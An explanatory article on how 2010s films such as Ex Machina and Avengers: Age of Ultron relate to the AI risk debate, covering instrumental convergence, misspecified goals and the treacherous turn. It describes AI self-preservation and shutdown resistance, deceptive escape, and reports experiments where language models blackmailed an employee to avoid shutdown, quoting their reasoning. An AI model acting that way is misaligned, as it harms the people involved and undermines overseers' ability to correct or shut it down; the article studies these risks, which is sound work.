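# Artificial intelligence in the film and television of the 2010s and its ties to the AI risk debate

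## What the AI risk debate was saying when these films were made

Between 2011 and 2020, many films and television series told stories about powerful artificial intelligence (AI), including the studio features *Avengers: Age of Ultron* and *Interstellar* and the long-running series *Person of Interest* and *Westworld*. In the same years, a small group of researchers, later joined by some famous scientists and technologists, warned the public that real AI might become dangerous and that safety work should start well before it did. The stories and the warnings overlapped often enough for viewers to notice. Some of the overlap came from contact between film-makers and researchers, and some from older stories that both groups knew. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of what the researchers were arguing and when.

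The debate was about *superintelligence*, meaning an AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every field, including law, chemistry and military planning, rather than only in one such as chess. The practical problem is called *alignment*, which means making an AI's aims match what people intend. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) retells an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a program is given the goal of making people smile. The programmers have jokes in mind, but paralyzing everyone's face into a permanent grin would meet the goal just as well.

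### Good's intelligence explosion

The oldest part of the argument comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", Good imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones still, so people would never need to invent anything again. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion".

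Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the twentieth century ended, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. That forecast turned out wrong. He was less sure that the machine would obey. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary film-maker James Barrat points out that people who quote Good's line about the last invention usually drop its final condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building the machine early. But in a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because competition between countries would stop anyone from holding the machines back.

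### Omohundro's chess robot

Good's argument barely covers what such a machine would try to do. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, took up that question in "The Basic AI Drives", which he presented at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, starts with a deliberately harmless example, a robot whose only goal is to play good chess, and assumes that it is powerful enough to foresee the effects of its actions. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so by its own standard shutdown is a very bad outcome, which it will act to prevent. More computers would let it play more and better chess, so it also has a reason to copy itself onto other machines and to take resources, regardless of who owns them.

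The same reasoning applies to changes to the robot's own program. A faster algorithm would help in every future game, so the robot has reason to improve itself. But a change that accidentally altered its goal would ruin every future game, so it also has reason to protect that goal. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist changes its goal to burning them, which is disastrous by the standard of its original goal. He doubted that simple barriers would prevent self-modification. If modifying itself served its goal, the robot would try to get around a lock on its code. If it had a built-in aversion to modifying itself, it could still build a second program to make the changes.

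None of this requires the machine to be angry or conscious. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to a point about the off switch and remarked that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it. He also recalled that the argument had angered some audience members at his lectures, who stood up, red in the face, and screamed.

The argument rests on narrower premises than the chess robot suggests. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, Eden (2016) notes that the argument applies only to machines that improve themselves and act to maximize a utility function (a numerical score for how desirable each outcome is), and that it relies on conditions such as free-market pressure. An ordinary chess program has no model of its own off switch, and the argument yields no prediction about it.

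### Bostrom's two theses and *Superintelligence*

Bostrom, who worked at Oxford, gave the argument its standard form. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends two theses, one of which is the *orthogonality thesis*, that any level of intelligence can, in principle, go with almost any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's later book, gives the example of an agent as intelligent as Einstein that wants only to count blades of grass.

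Bostrom answers the objection that such an intelligent machine would notice that its goal was pointless or wrong. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Even if moral truths exist, and anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, a machine could have this skill but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. This is a claim about what is possible, and Bostrom adds in a note that it does not show how easy it would be for engineers to give a machine any particular goal, including a benevolent one.

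The second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that very different goals give an agent the same subgoals. A machine that calculates digits of pi and a machine that makes paperclips both need electricity and hardware, and both fail if someone unplugs them. Bostrom lists five such subgoals: preserving itself, keeping its goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving its technology, and acquiring resources. A modest goal gives less protection than it seems to, because an AI told to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to recheck the count.

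Bostrom credits Omohundro with the idea but dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge. Nearly everyone has a reason to file a tax return, for example, but few people feel an urge to do it. Bostrom also puts limits on the thesis that popular versions tend to leave out. An agent that has rivals of similar strength, or no easy way to get resources, may find that expansion is not worth the effort. An observer who knows the subgoals still cannot predict which actions a very capable agent would choose to reach them.

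Together, the theses describe a machine that cooperates with people only as long as cooperation produces more digits of pi. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) gave the name "treacherous turn" to the moment when such an AI stops cooperating, perhaps after hiding its plan until nobody could resist. The book brought the argument to general readers. When it came out, Bostrom compared humanity's position under a superintelligence to that of the many animal species whose fate now depends on people, except that people get to make the first move (Oxford Martin School, 2014).

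*Superintelligence* also restates Good's explosion as a fraction:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the next improvement is to make. At first the developers supply the effort. Past a "crossover point" the AI supplies most of it, so optimization power rises with the AI's ability. If recalcitrance does not rise as fast, the AI improves at an accelerating rate.

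Brundage collects three objections to this picture. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is many separate mental skills, so it can't be improved in one place, and one project could not plausibly outrun the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who studied the book closely, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology speeds it up, which weakens the link between effort and growth. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suspected that complexity might stop machines from becoming more intelligent, as it may have stopped brains, so that what Bostrom calls recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, might climb steeply.

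All three objections concern how fast an AI would improve and whether one system could pull far ahead. They matter a great deal for the scenario of a sudden takeover, and Brundage, who admired the book, thought it hardly settled that question. They weaken the two theses much less, because an AI that improved slowly and had a bad goal would still have a reason to avoid being switched off.

### A very small field

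Hardly anyone worked on these problems in 2011. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) described the institute as the only organization dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs had founded the nonprofit in 2000. In December 2011, it told supporters that it had seven staff, an annual payroll of about $350,000 and roughly $500,000 in the bank (Singularity Institute, 2011). About 1,000 people attended its yearly conference. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

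The other center was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, which Bostrom founded in 2005. It studied AI alongside subjects as varied as human enhancement and the search for extraterrestrial life. In April 2014 it still had only twelve staff and ran on about £700,000 a year (Future of Humanity Institute, 2014).

Funding for AI safety grew after the book came out. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts total spending at $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at those two institutes. It estimates $3.3 million for 2015 and $6.6 million for 2016, by which time more than 50 organizations had some program in the area. The industry share of those figures is a rough guess. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, the first large gift was $10 million from Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, to the Future of Life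 Institute, a nonprofit, to pass on to researchers. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records that Open Philanthropy, a major charitable funder, made AI safety a focus area in 2016.

The table sets the main films and series beside events in the debate. Release dates are for the United States or Britain.

| Year | Film and television | AI risk debate |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | *Person of Interest* begins (September); *Black Mirror* begins (December) | Singularity Institute has seven staff |
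| 2012 | *Person of Interest* continues | Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" (May) |
| 2013 | *Her* (December) | Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* |
| 2014 | *Transcendence* (April); *Automata* (October); *Interstellar* and *Big Hero 6* (November) | Scientists' article with *Transcendence* as its news peg (spring); *Superintelligence* (summer) |
| 2015 | *Ex Machina* (January); *Chappie* (March); *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (May) | Open letter on research priorities and Musk's $10 million (January); open letter on autonomous weapons (July) |
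| 2016 | *Person of Interest* ends (June); *Westworld* begins (October) | Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus; "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"; Center for Human-Compatible AI opens |
| 2017 | *Black Mirror*, "Metalhead" (December) | Asilomar AI Principles (January) |
| 2018 | *Upgrade* (June) | "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2019 | *I Am Mother* (June) | Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* |
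| 2020 | *Westworld*, third season (March) | Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* |

### Documented links and resemblances

Treating the right-hand column as the cause of any single work in the middle one requires evidence. A *documented link* is a tie between a work and the risk debate that an adviser, an interview or a citation proves. A *resemblance* is a likeness to an alignment idea that viewers noticed, with no evidence that the makers drew on it.

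Good, who thought of the intelligence explosion, advised the director Stanley Kubrick on computers for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills most of the crew. That doesn't show that HAL behaves as it does because of anything Good told Kubrick. The same caution applies to documented links from the 2010s, since an adviser may have checked only the physics, and a director promoting a film may oversimplify its origins.

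A resemblance is even weaker evidence of influence, partly because of the dates. *Person of Interest* premiered before Bostrom published the 2012 paper, and nearly three years before *Superintelligence*. *Age of Ultron* opened after the book came out but began shooting before it, in early 2014. The dates don't rule out the influence of Good or Omohundro in either case, since a curious screenwriter could have found their papers.

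The films and the AI risk debate also share older sources. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces the idea of superintelligence back to Good and to Turing, who in 1951 wondered whether people could keep thinking machines under control by turning off the power. HAL fought its own shutdown on screen in 1968, so a writer in 2013 who wanted a machine that resists the off switch had a famous model and didn't need the idea of instrumental convergence. Stories about wishes that come true too literally are centuries older. Thrillers also need an opponent that the hero can't simply unplug, so their machine villains tend to act to preserve themselves.

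When an essay on AI risk resembles a film, the essayist may have borrowed from the film rather than the other way round. Eden observes that philosophers and scientists used films to explain their ideas, and that critics then attacked film plots as though the researchers had proposed them. A lack of evidence that filmmakers knew of the debate does not prove that they were unaware of it, since screenwriters seldom say publicly what they have read.

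## Malice, wrong goals and awakened minds as reasons for danger

Films and AI risk research often presented the same danger, that a powerful AI might kill people, but explained it differently. *Malice* means wanting to harm people for its own sake, out of hatred or revenge. A *misspecified goal* is an objective that leaves out something its designers cared about, so an AI that pursues it well does harm. The *awakened mind* is a story device in which an AI becomes conscious and so wants freedom or rights, and people get hurt when they stand in its way.

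Suppose an AI that runs a city's power grid cuts off a hospital. It might hate people, it might have an objective that includes saving electricity but not the patients' welfare, or it might be using the hospital as leverage to get its operators to release it. The blackout looks the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires asking hypothetical questions.

An AI that harms patients to save electricity would do so even if it felt nothing, and adding the patients to its objective would stop it. An AI that hates people or wants to get out would lose its motive if it had no feelings, but correcting its objective would make no difference. Of these two, only the one that wants to get out would stop if people let it go.

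| Motive | Still harmful if it felt nothing? | Stops if its objective is right? | Stops if people let it go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | No | No | No |
| Misspecified goal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Awakened mind | No | No | Yes |

The question about the objective applies only after the correction has succeeded. That correction may be hard, since a machine with a misspecified goal has the same reason to protect its goal as Omohundro's chess robot does. It might fight its programmers as hard as a prisoner fights the guards, so the fight alone would not reveal its motive.

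### Why researchers stress competence

In *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the Future of Life Institute describes a kind of news story that makes many AI researchers roll their eyes. The headline warns of a robot uprising, and the picture shows an evil-looking robot with a weapon. The institute says these stories summarize the scenario that researchers don't worry about, and combine up to three mistakes, about consciousness, evil and robots.

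The institute points out that a pedestrian hit by a driverless car is no better off if the car isn't conscious. A machine also doesn't need feelings to have a goal, at least in the sense that a heat-seeking missile has one. An AI wouldn't need a robot body to be dangerous, because with an internet connection it could manipulate markets or pay people to act for it. The institute's concern is competence rather than evil. People who build a hydroelectric dam may drown the ants living there, though they rarely hate ants.

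Eden illustrates the same contrast between malevolence and indifference with examples from farming and hunting. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, without any wish to enslave pigs. Hunters wiped out the sea mink without intending to. Eden expects indifference to grow with the gap in intelligence.

He also describes a well-meaning AI that decides people would be best off on hallucinogenic drugs for the rest of their lives. Its objective leaves out freedom and autonomy, so it is misspecified, like the paperclip maker's. "Indifference" is an odd word for this case, since the AI is trying to help.

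The animal examples show that great harm doesn't require hatred, but not that anyone will build a machine so far ahead of people. Eden doubts that a machine would be malicious because emotions such as hatred are unlikely to appear in it spontaneously. That argument is weaker if the machine learns its behavior from human writing.

The awakened mind does share one feature with the researchers' scenarios, which is sudden change. *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?*, an online explainer, notes that an AI might become much more capable in a short time. To an observer, this could look like waking up, whether or not the machine felt anything.

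### Ava in *Ex Machina*

Eden names *Ex Machina* (2015), written and directed by Alex Garland, as a film whose AI is subtler and more rational than the killer machines of *The Terminator*. The film is also hard to classify under the three motives. Nathan, who runs a technology company, invites an employee named Caleb to his remote house to judge whether a robot called Ava is conscious. Ava wins Caleb's sympathy and warns him not to trust Nathan. When Caleb learns that Nathan plans to wipe her memory and build a newer model, he helps her escape. Nathan then tells him that the real test was whether Ava could escape by using him. Ava and another robot kill Nathan, and Ava leaves Caleb locked in the house.

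Many details support reading Ava as a conscious prisoner. Nathan has recordings of earlier models, one of which beats on a door until her arms break. Ava tells Caleb that she would like to stand at a busy intersection, and she goes to one at the end, when she has nobody left to persuade. She smiles when no one is watching. Garland says in WYPR's *More fear of human intelligence than artificial intelligence in Ex Machina* (2015) that he gave her a "slightly nursery" sound to suggest innocence.

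The events of *Ex Machina* also fit an AI that pursues a goal and feels nothing. Nathan made escape Ava's task and Caleb her means of achieving it, and she abandons Caleb once he has served his purpose. Viewers can infer little about her final goal from her escape, because escaping would help with many different goals, a pattern called instrumental convergence. On this reading, Nathan's test rewarded escape and left out the safety of the people in the house, so he and Caleb are victims of a misspecified goal.

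Ava could be both conscious and calculating. A conscious being can plan coldly, and a machine built to escape might come to enjoy being outside. In an early conversation that *It's Time to Ditch the Turing Test* (2024) quotes, Caleb tells Nathan that playing chess against a computer shows whether it makes good moves, but not whether it knows that it is playing. Ava's escape likewise shows that she plans well, but not whether she is conscious.

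Asking what Ava would have done in other circumstances only slightly narrows the possible explanations for her behavior in Ex Machina. Malice explains some of it, since she tells Nathan that he has made something that hates him. But she doesn't attack anyone else once she is free, and she would probably have left Nathan alone if he had opened the door. If she is a prisoner trying to escape, her treatment of Caleb is harder to explain, because he had already helped her when she left him to die. She may have feared that he would expose her, or she may have given his life no weight in her plan. A prisoner and a machine pursuing a goal would both resist Nathan's reprogramming, so her resistance doesn't show which explanation is right.

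Garland took the idea for *Ex Machina* from a book about consciousness and did not set out to dramatize a misspecified goal. He told Scientific American that the idea came to him while he was trying to follow the arguments in *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010), in which Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, tries to explain consciousness in physical terms. In *Writer/Director Alex Garland Discusses His Latest AI-Inspired Film 'Ex Machina'*, Garland told Popular Science that he felt instinctively drawn to the argument, which covers both machines and humans. He sent Shanahan the script to check, and Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017) introduces Shanahan as one of the film's scientific advisers.

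This is a documented link between the film and Shanahan, an AI researcher who published a book on superintelligence, *The Technological Singularity*, in 2015. But the influence Garland describes concerns consciousness, so it isn't evidence that he took the escape plot from Omohundro or Bostrom. Shanahan joined the AI company DeepMind after working on the film, in 2017 according to his Imperial College London biography.

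Shanahan thought that Caleb's test improved on the Turing test, in which a hidden machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He told The Escapist that Caleb can see that Ava is a robot, and the question is whether he still feels that she is conscious. This tests Caleb's reactions well, but it has an obvious flaw as a test of Ava, because Nathan chose Caleb as the judge and designed her to attract him. Oliveira and Yadollahi, who analyzed robots in popular films, quote other scholars making this criticism.

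Garland didn't settle Ava's nature in interviews either, and *Alex Garland is fine with not having answers for Ex Machina's questions* (Robinson, 2015) describes him as content to leave the film's questions open. According to Summify's summary of the Y Combinator interview, Shanahan recalled a cut scene that would have shown the world as Ava perceives it, through waveforms and measurements of faces. The scene would have made her more alien, though an alien mind could still be conscious.

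### How often screen robots turn on people

Several researchers have surveyed robots across many films. In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021) cataloged 108 robots from 134 popular films and series. Of the 59 that work as servants or assistants, 49 are loyal to their owners. In 15% of the films, a robot starts out in service but leaves it during the story.

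Hostile machines are more common in other counts. Oliveira and Yadollahi examined 34 films and franchises and found that robots tend to be either very sociable or violent, with sociable ones slightly more common. For Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, a newsletter writer trained a model to sort more than 24,000 film summaries from Wikipedia. The model classed the AI as a villain in about half of the films that featured AI, and that share has barely changed in seventy years.

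The numbers differ partly because the samples do, and because loyalty among servants is a narrower measure than villainy among all AI characters. Saffari and colleagues also drew almost entirely on English-language films, mostly American and western European, and chose them largely for their popularity. Some of their choices are debatable. Their entries for 2015 include F.R.I.D.A.Y., the software assistant in *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, but omit Ultron, the film's villain. They count Samantha, the operating system in *Her*, among the robots that stay in service to the end, although she leaves her user.

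None of the three counts records motive. Saffari and colleagues sorted robots by overall behavior, with labels such as good, evil and neutral, which puts an AI that hates people in the same group as one with a badly written objective. A robot that follows a harmful order exactly could count as loyal. A robot that leaves service may have been reprogrammed, so its leaving doesn't show that it woke up and wanted its freedom. The counts are good evidence that helpful machines are common on screen, but they don't show how often films depict a misspecified goal.

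### What the awakened-mind story gets right

Researchers who set consciousness aside are asking what an AI might do to people. Stories about awakened minds also deal with what people might do to an AI. In *Ex Machina*, Nathan has imprisoned and killed a series of people if Ava and the earlier models are conscious, but has only damaged equipment if they feel nothing.

Outside fiction, Shanahan asks in *Consciousness In Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* whether a machine with human-level intelligence, if it were conscious, could suffer or feel joy, whether it would deserve the same rights as a human, and whether anyone should build it. Garland takes a similar view of the practical problem in PRI's *Ex Machina director Alex Garland says love your robot* (2018), where he treats the arrival of AI as inevitable and is more interested in how people will deal with it.

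Whether machines are conscious could also change what counts as a good outcome. A reader's comment under *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that building machines to serve humans is an obvious aim only if the machines have no moral value. If they matter as people do, the commenter argues, a future in which they gradually replace humans might not be a nightmare. That is a minority view in the risk debate, and it doesn't follow from consciousness alone, since conscious machines could still be cruel. But the Future of Life Institute's example of a pedestrian hit by a car doesn't answer it, because whether the car feels anything matters a great deal to how people should treat it, even if it makes no difference to the pedestrian.

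### Stories of hostile AI as training data

Language models could be dangerous for a reason other than malice, wrong goals or awakened minds. They learn from enormous amounts of human text, including stories about machines that turn on their makers. They might imitate those machines even if they feel nothing and nobody gave them a bad objective.

In a 2025 test, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave AI systems control of email in an invented organization. In one version, the model learned that an employee named Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair, and some earlier Claude models did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*.

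*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces some of the reasoning that a model wrote before it chose blackmail. The model had been instructed to serve American interests, and it noted that it couldn't do so after a shutdown. This is the chess robot's argument for staying switched on, and the passage contains no hatred or plea for freedom. The model could have worked this out for itself, or picked it up from fiction or from the writings of people who warn about AI.

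Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of such text directly. They compared four versions of a fairly small model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with unfriendly characters such as HAL 9000. The other two got the ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents in which AIs faced high-stakes choices, choosing badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film plot summaries.

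The team then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was harmful in a way that would help an AI survive, gain power or keep its goals. The table gives the share of harmful choices. The new topics are those the team wrote no artificial documents about.

| Training text | Topics in the added documents | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
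| Most discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones. Random guessing would give 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% stayed close to chance, and it disappeared on new topics. But when the bad examples came only in the last 1% of training, the model made the harmful choice 74% of the time, and 68% of the time on new topics.

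Tice and colleagues then trained all the models further, the way companies turn a text predictor into an assistant. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on good examples chose harm 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the version trained on bad examples throughout also chose harm less often than the ordinary one, at 21%. The team suggests that early exposure may make bad behavior easier to train away later.

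These are multiple-choice answers from small models, and the team trained each version only once. The filter removed news and research about AI as well as fiction, so the results don't show the effect of films or novels alone.

Kutasov and colleagues tried to fix the behavior in much larger models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name. The researchers think the model was treating the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and falling back on how AIs behave in such stories, which it "most likely" learned from science fiction.

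Anthropic put this more strongly in public, saying it believed the original source of the behavior was internet text that portrays AI as evil (Euronews, 2026). The experiments don't establish this, because nobody at Anthropic trained a Claude model without the hostile stories to see whether the blackmail disappeared. Nor does the improvement from stories about good AIs prove that hostile stories caused the behavior. Training Claude on conversations in which it advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, without any such stories, also brought harmful behavior down to about 1% across three tests. Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of the behavior to a gap in Claude's safety training, which consisted mostly of chat and rarely covered situations where the model could act on its own.

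The two teams also got different results from fiction. Tice and colleagues rewrote old novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, to give the characters a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories helped much less than the artificial documents, perhaps because most of the text was about plot and scenery, or because a small model couldn't apply a lesson from a novel to a decision about its own shutdown. Anthropic's stories explained the AI's reasons and how it handled difficult feelings. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether these details made the stories effective, or whether any stories about kind machines would have worked as well.

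## A peacekeeping program that turns on people in Avengers: Age of Ultron

*Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), written and directed by Joss Whedon, is about an AI asked to bring world peace. Tony Stark, an inventor and former arms manufacturer who fights as the superhero Iron Man, fears another alien invasion and doubts that his team, the Avengers, can hold it off. He tells his colleague Bruce Banner that he sees "a suit of armor around the world" (quoted in Shmoop's *Avengers* study guide). The armor would be an AI called Ultron, in charge of peacekeeping robots everywhere. Soon after starting up, Ultron concludes that peace requires human extinction. Television comedies of the decade played the same error for laughs. Whedon's film sold more than $1.4 billion in tickets.

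### From peace to extinction

Stark doesn't know how to write such an AI. He and Banner find one inside the gem of a captured alien scepter and, without telling most of their team, spend days trying and failing to connect it to the defense program. Stark's software assistant J.A.R.V.I.S. solves the problem while everyone is at a party, as Shmoop recounts, and Ultron wakes. J.A.R.V.I.S. asks to contact Stark, but Ultron disables him, builds a body out of Iron Man parts and interrupts the party to announce that peace depends on getting rid of the Avengers.

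In between, Ultron reads. Live Science's *How Real-Life AI Rivals 'Ultron'* describes him as mastering 3,000 years of human history in a flash, without the maturity to handle it. Much of that history is war. No character lays out the whole inference, but it seems to run like this:

1. Ultron's task is to bring peace to the world.
2. The world is at peace whenever nobody is fighting. **(This premise fails.)**
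3. People have fought throughout recorded history, and nothing has stopped them for good.
4. So as long as people exist, some of them will probably fight.
5. If no people exist, nobody will fight.
6. So extinction is the surest way to complete the task.

The argument goes wrong at the second premise. Its test for peace is fair in a world that has people in it, but Stark never thought to add that condition because no human listener would need it. A critic might also attack the fourth premise, since a violent past doesn't prove a violent future, but Ultron needs only a small chance of another war to prefer a world where war is impossible.

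In *Building Ultron* (Godwin, 2015), a post on a neuroscience site, Ultron takes a directive to protect the planet as permission to wipe out humanity. This objective differs slightly from "bring peace", but both leave out the survival of the people who gave the order.

### Why an optimizer goes to extremes

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a general reason to expect this kind of result. When a system optimizes an objective that depends on only some of the variables in its world, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the outcome may be terrible. Russell compares this to the old stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which a person's wish comes true exactly as worded but isn't what the person wanted.

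Variables go to extremes because the objective doesn't penalize moving them. Suppose a program divides a city's budget of 100 between police and hospitals to minimize crime. If each extra unit of police spending prevents even a little more crime, the program will spend all 100 on police and nothing on hospitals, because hospital spending isn't part of its score.

A toy version of Stark's request works the same way. A planner must minimize armed conflict after year one and can choose from three plans. The numbers are invented.

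| Plan | Conflicts in year one | Conflicts in each later year | People alive after year one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 100 | Nearly everyone |
| Worldwide policing | 10 | 10 | Nearly everyone |
| Extinction | 500 | 0 | Nobody |

The objective covers only the third column, conflict. The planner picks extinction because it cuts conflict by 100%, while policing cuts it by 90%.

Counting the first year favors policing only over periods shorter than 50 years. Over *T* years, policing leads to 10*T* conflicts, while extinction leads to 500 in the first year and none afterward, so extinction produces fewer conflicts over any longer period. A penalty for deaths after year one would change nothing, because nobody would be left to die. A rule that everyone must stay alive does exclude extinction, but it doesn't protect freedom, so the planner could still bring conflict to zero by locking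 each person in a separate cell.

Russell's "often" is an important qualification. The forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions whether his claim is obvious. The claim seems likely to hold when a system maximizes or minimizes something to values nobody would normally see, but it is less clear when the system only has to reach a plausible value. If Stark had asked for 90% less conflict, policing would have been enough. But a planner that tries to be as certain as possible of hitting that target might still choose extinction over policing, because only policing could fail. Similarly, Bostrom describes a machine that only has to make 32 paperclips but recounts them endlessly to be more certain it has succeeded.

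Whedon can't have taken the plot from Russell's comment, which appeared in November 2014, three months after the main shoot ended. In SlashFilm's *Joss Whedon Initially Didn't Want To Return For 'Avengers'*, an interview from the set in June 2014, he recalls deciding that a second film needed Ultron, a villain from Marvel's comics, before he agreed to direct the first. The plot resembles Russell's argument, but there is no documented link between them.

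### How much of it is malice

Ultron is a poor example of a machine that merely follows a bad objective, because he is also angry, vain and sarcastic, and he resents Stark. When Wanda Maximoff, who at first takes his side, asks whether he has come to end the Avengers, his answer combines a goal with a grudge: "I've come to save the world. But also...yeah" (quoted in Shmoop's *Ultron (James Spader)*).

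In interviews, Whedon emphasized Ultron's grudge. He said in 2015 that Ultron's pain was "very, very real to me" and that Ultron can't control how it makes him behave, according to remarks Uproxx took from Vulture. He had earlier told SlashFilm that he wanted viewers to understand this pain and to feel that Ultron would never grasp that he wasn't the hero. When an interviewer there suggested a parallel with Frankenstein, Whedon replied that Marvel's world is full of people who think they have the next big idea, which is usually a very bad one.

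In the comics, a scientist named Hank Pym builds Ultron. Director Joss Whedon gave that role to Tony Stark because Ultron "needs to be the brainchild of the Avengers", as East Idaho News' *"Avengers" Director Joss Whedon Talks "Age of Ultron"* (2015) quotes him. Empire's *Joss Whedon Talks Avengers* jokes about Ultron's "daddy issues".

A misspecified goal explains much of what Ultron does. As instrumental convergence predicts, he silences J.A.R.V.I.S. before Stark can hear the alarm, improves his own body, gathers rare metal, builds an army, and hides his extinction plan from Wanda and her brother. They turn on him when she reads his mind and discovers the plan.

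Some of Ultron's other choices make no sense for a planner. He gives up the advantage of surprise by walking into a party and introducing himself to the people most able to stop him. He also doesn't stick to one goal. In the speech that SF Encyclopedia's *Avengers* reproduces, he complains that humanity "had every opportunity to improve" and recalls Noah's flood and the dinosaurs, which sounds more like punishing the guilty than preventing war. Elsewhere, he asks how humanity can be saved if it isn't allowed to evolve, which implies that some people would survive. Omohundro's chess robot would protect its goal from this kind of drift.

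Most or all of Ultron's mind existed in the gem before Stark found it. Stark may simply have woken that mind and given it an idea, so it isn't clear that his request ever became its objective in the way that winning is the objective of a chess program.

The misspecified goal starts the plot, and malice accounts for much of what follows. An extinction plan could still follow from the six premises if Ultron were not angry, and it would be more dangerous because he would keep it secret. Ultron as Whedon describes him might well find another reason to punish Stark even if his objective were corrected.

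### Vision, the second attempt

Ultron forces a scientist to make him a better body out of synthetic tissue, metal and the scepter's gem. The Avengers steal it, and Stark tries again to create an AI that will protect people. He and Banner load J.A.R.V.I.S. into the body over the violent objections of some teammates, and Thor, the Norse god on the team, helps bring it to life. The new being, Vision, sides with humanity and destroys Ultron's last robot.

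Vision has the same gem as Ultron and two of the same makers, who are in just as much of a hurry. The obvious difference is that they also use J.A.R.V.I.S., who has served Stark for years. This partly resembles a strategy that Omohundro advocated and Barrat recommends in *Bow Down Humans! Could an Evil AI Like Ultron Become Our Master?* (2015), which is to start with a limited AI whose behavior people can predict and use it to build the next one up. But Omohundro wanted small steps, while Stark combines a familiar assistant with an alien mind that he has already failed to understand once.

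Several other things differ too, including the living tissue and the presence of the whole team when Vision wakes, so the plot doesn't isolate a cause. Whedon settles the matter by having Vision lift Thor's hammer, which only someone worthy can do, and the team trusts him. On this account, good character makes the difference, and the Avengers can check it immediately. Engineers have no such test. A cooperative AI and one that was only pretending would both say reassuring things, and without the hammer the Avengers would have had to judge Vision by what he said.

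Philosophy Now's *Avengers Age of Ultron* concludes that the film isn't Luddite, meaning hostile to machines as such. Vision is the best evidence for that. He also makes the film a strange warning, since Stark creates him by repeating the gamble that nearly ended the world, and this time it works.

### What AI researchers said in 2015

Computer scientists who commented on the film were mostly unworried. Daniel Weld of the University of Washington told *Bow Down Humans!* that an AI developing free will and trying to hurt people was "pretty far fetched", and that he would worry more about biotechnology or an asteroid. He thought AI was a collection of separate abilities, and that people who predict doom mistakenly imagine it as a single integrated one. His colleague Hannaneh Hajishirzi didn't expect AI to turn evil, and thought it wouldn't be capable of acting against its designers for at least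 25 years.

Barrat disagreed in the same article. He expected a superintelligence to resist being unplugged and to seek resources, and he feared that so many films about rogue AI had dulled viewers to the real issue. He noted that humans always win in Hollywood. His present-day example was Knight Capital, a trading firm whose algorithms made a $460 million error in 2012. That error was a bug, though, and is better evidence of the danger of giving software control than of any drive to survive.

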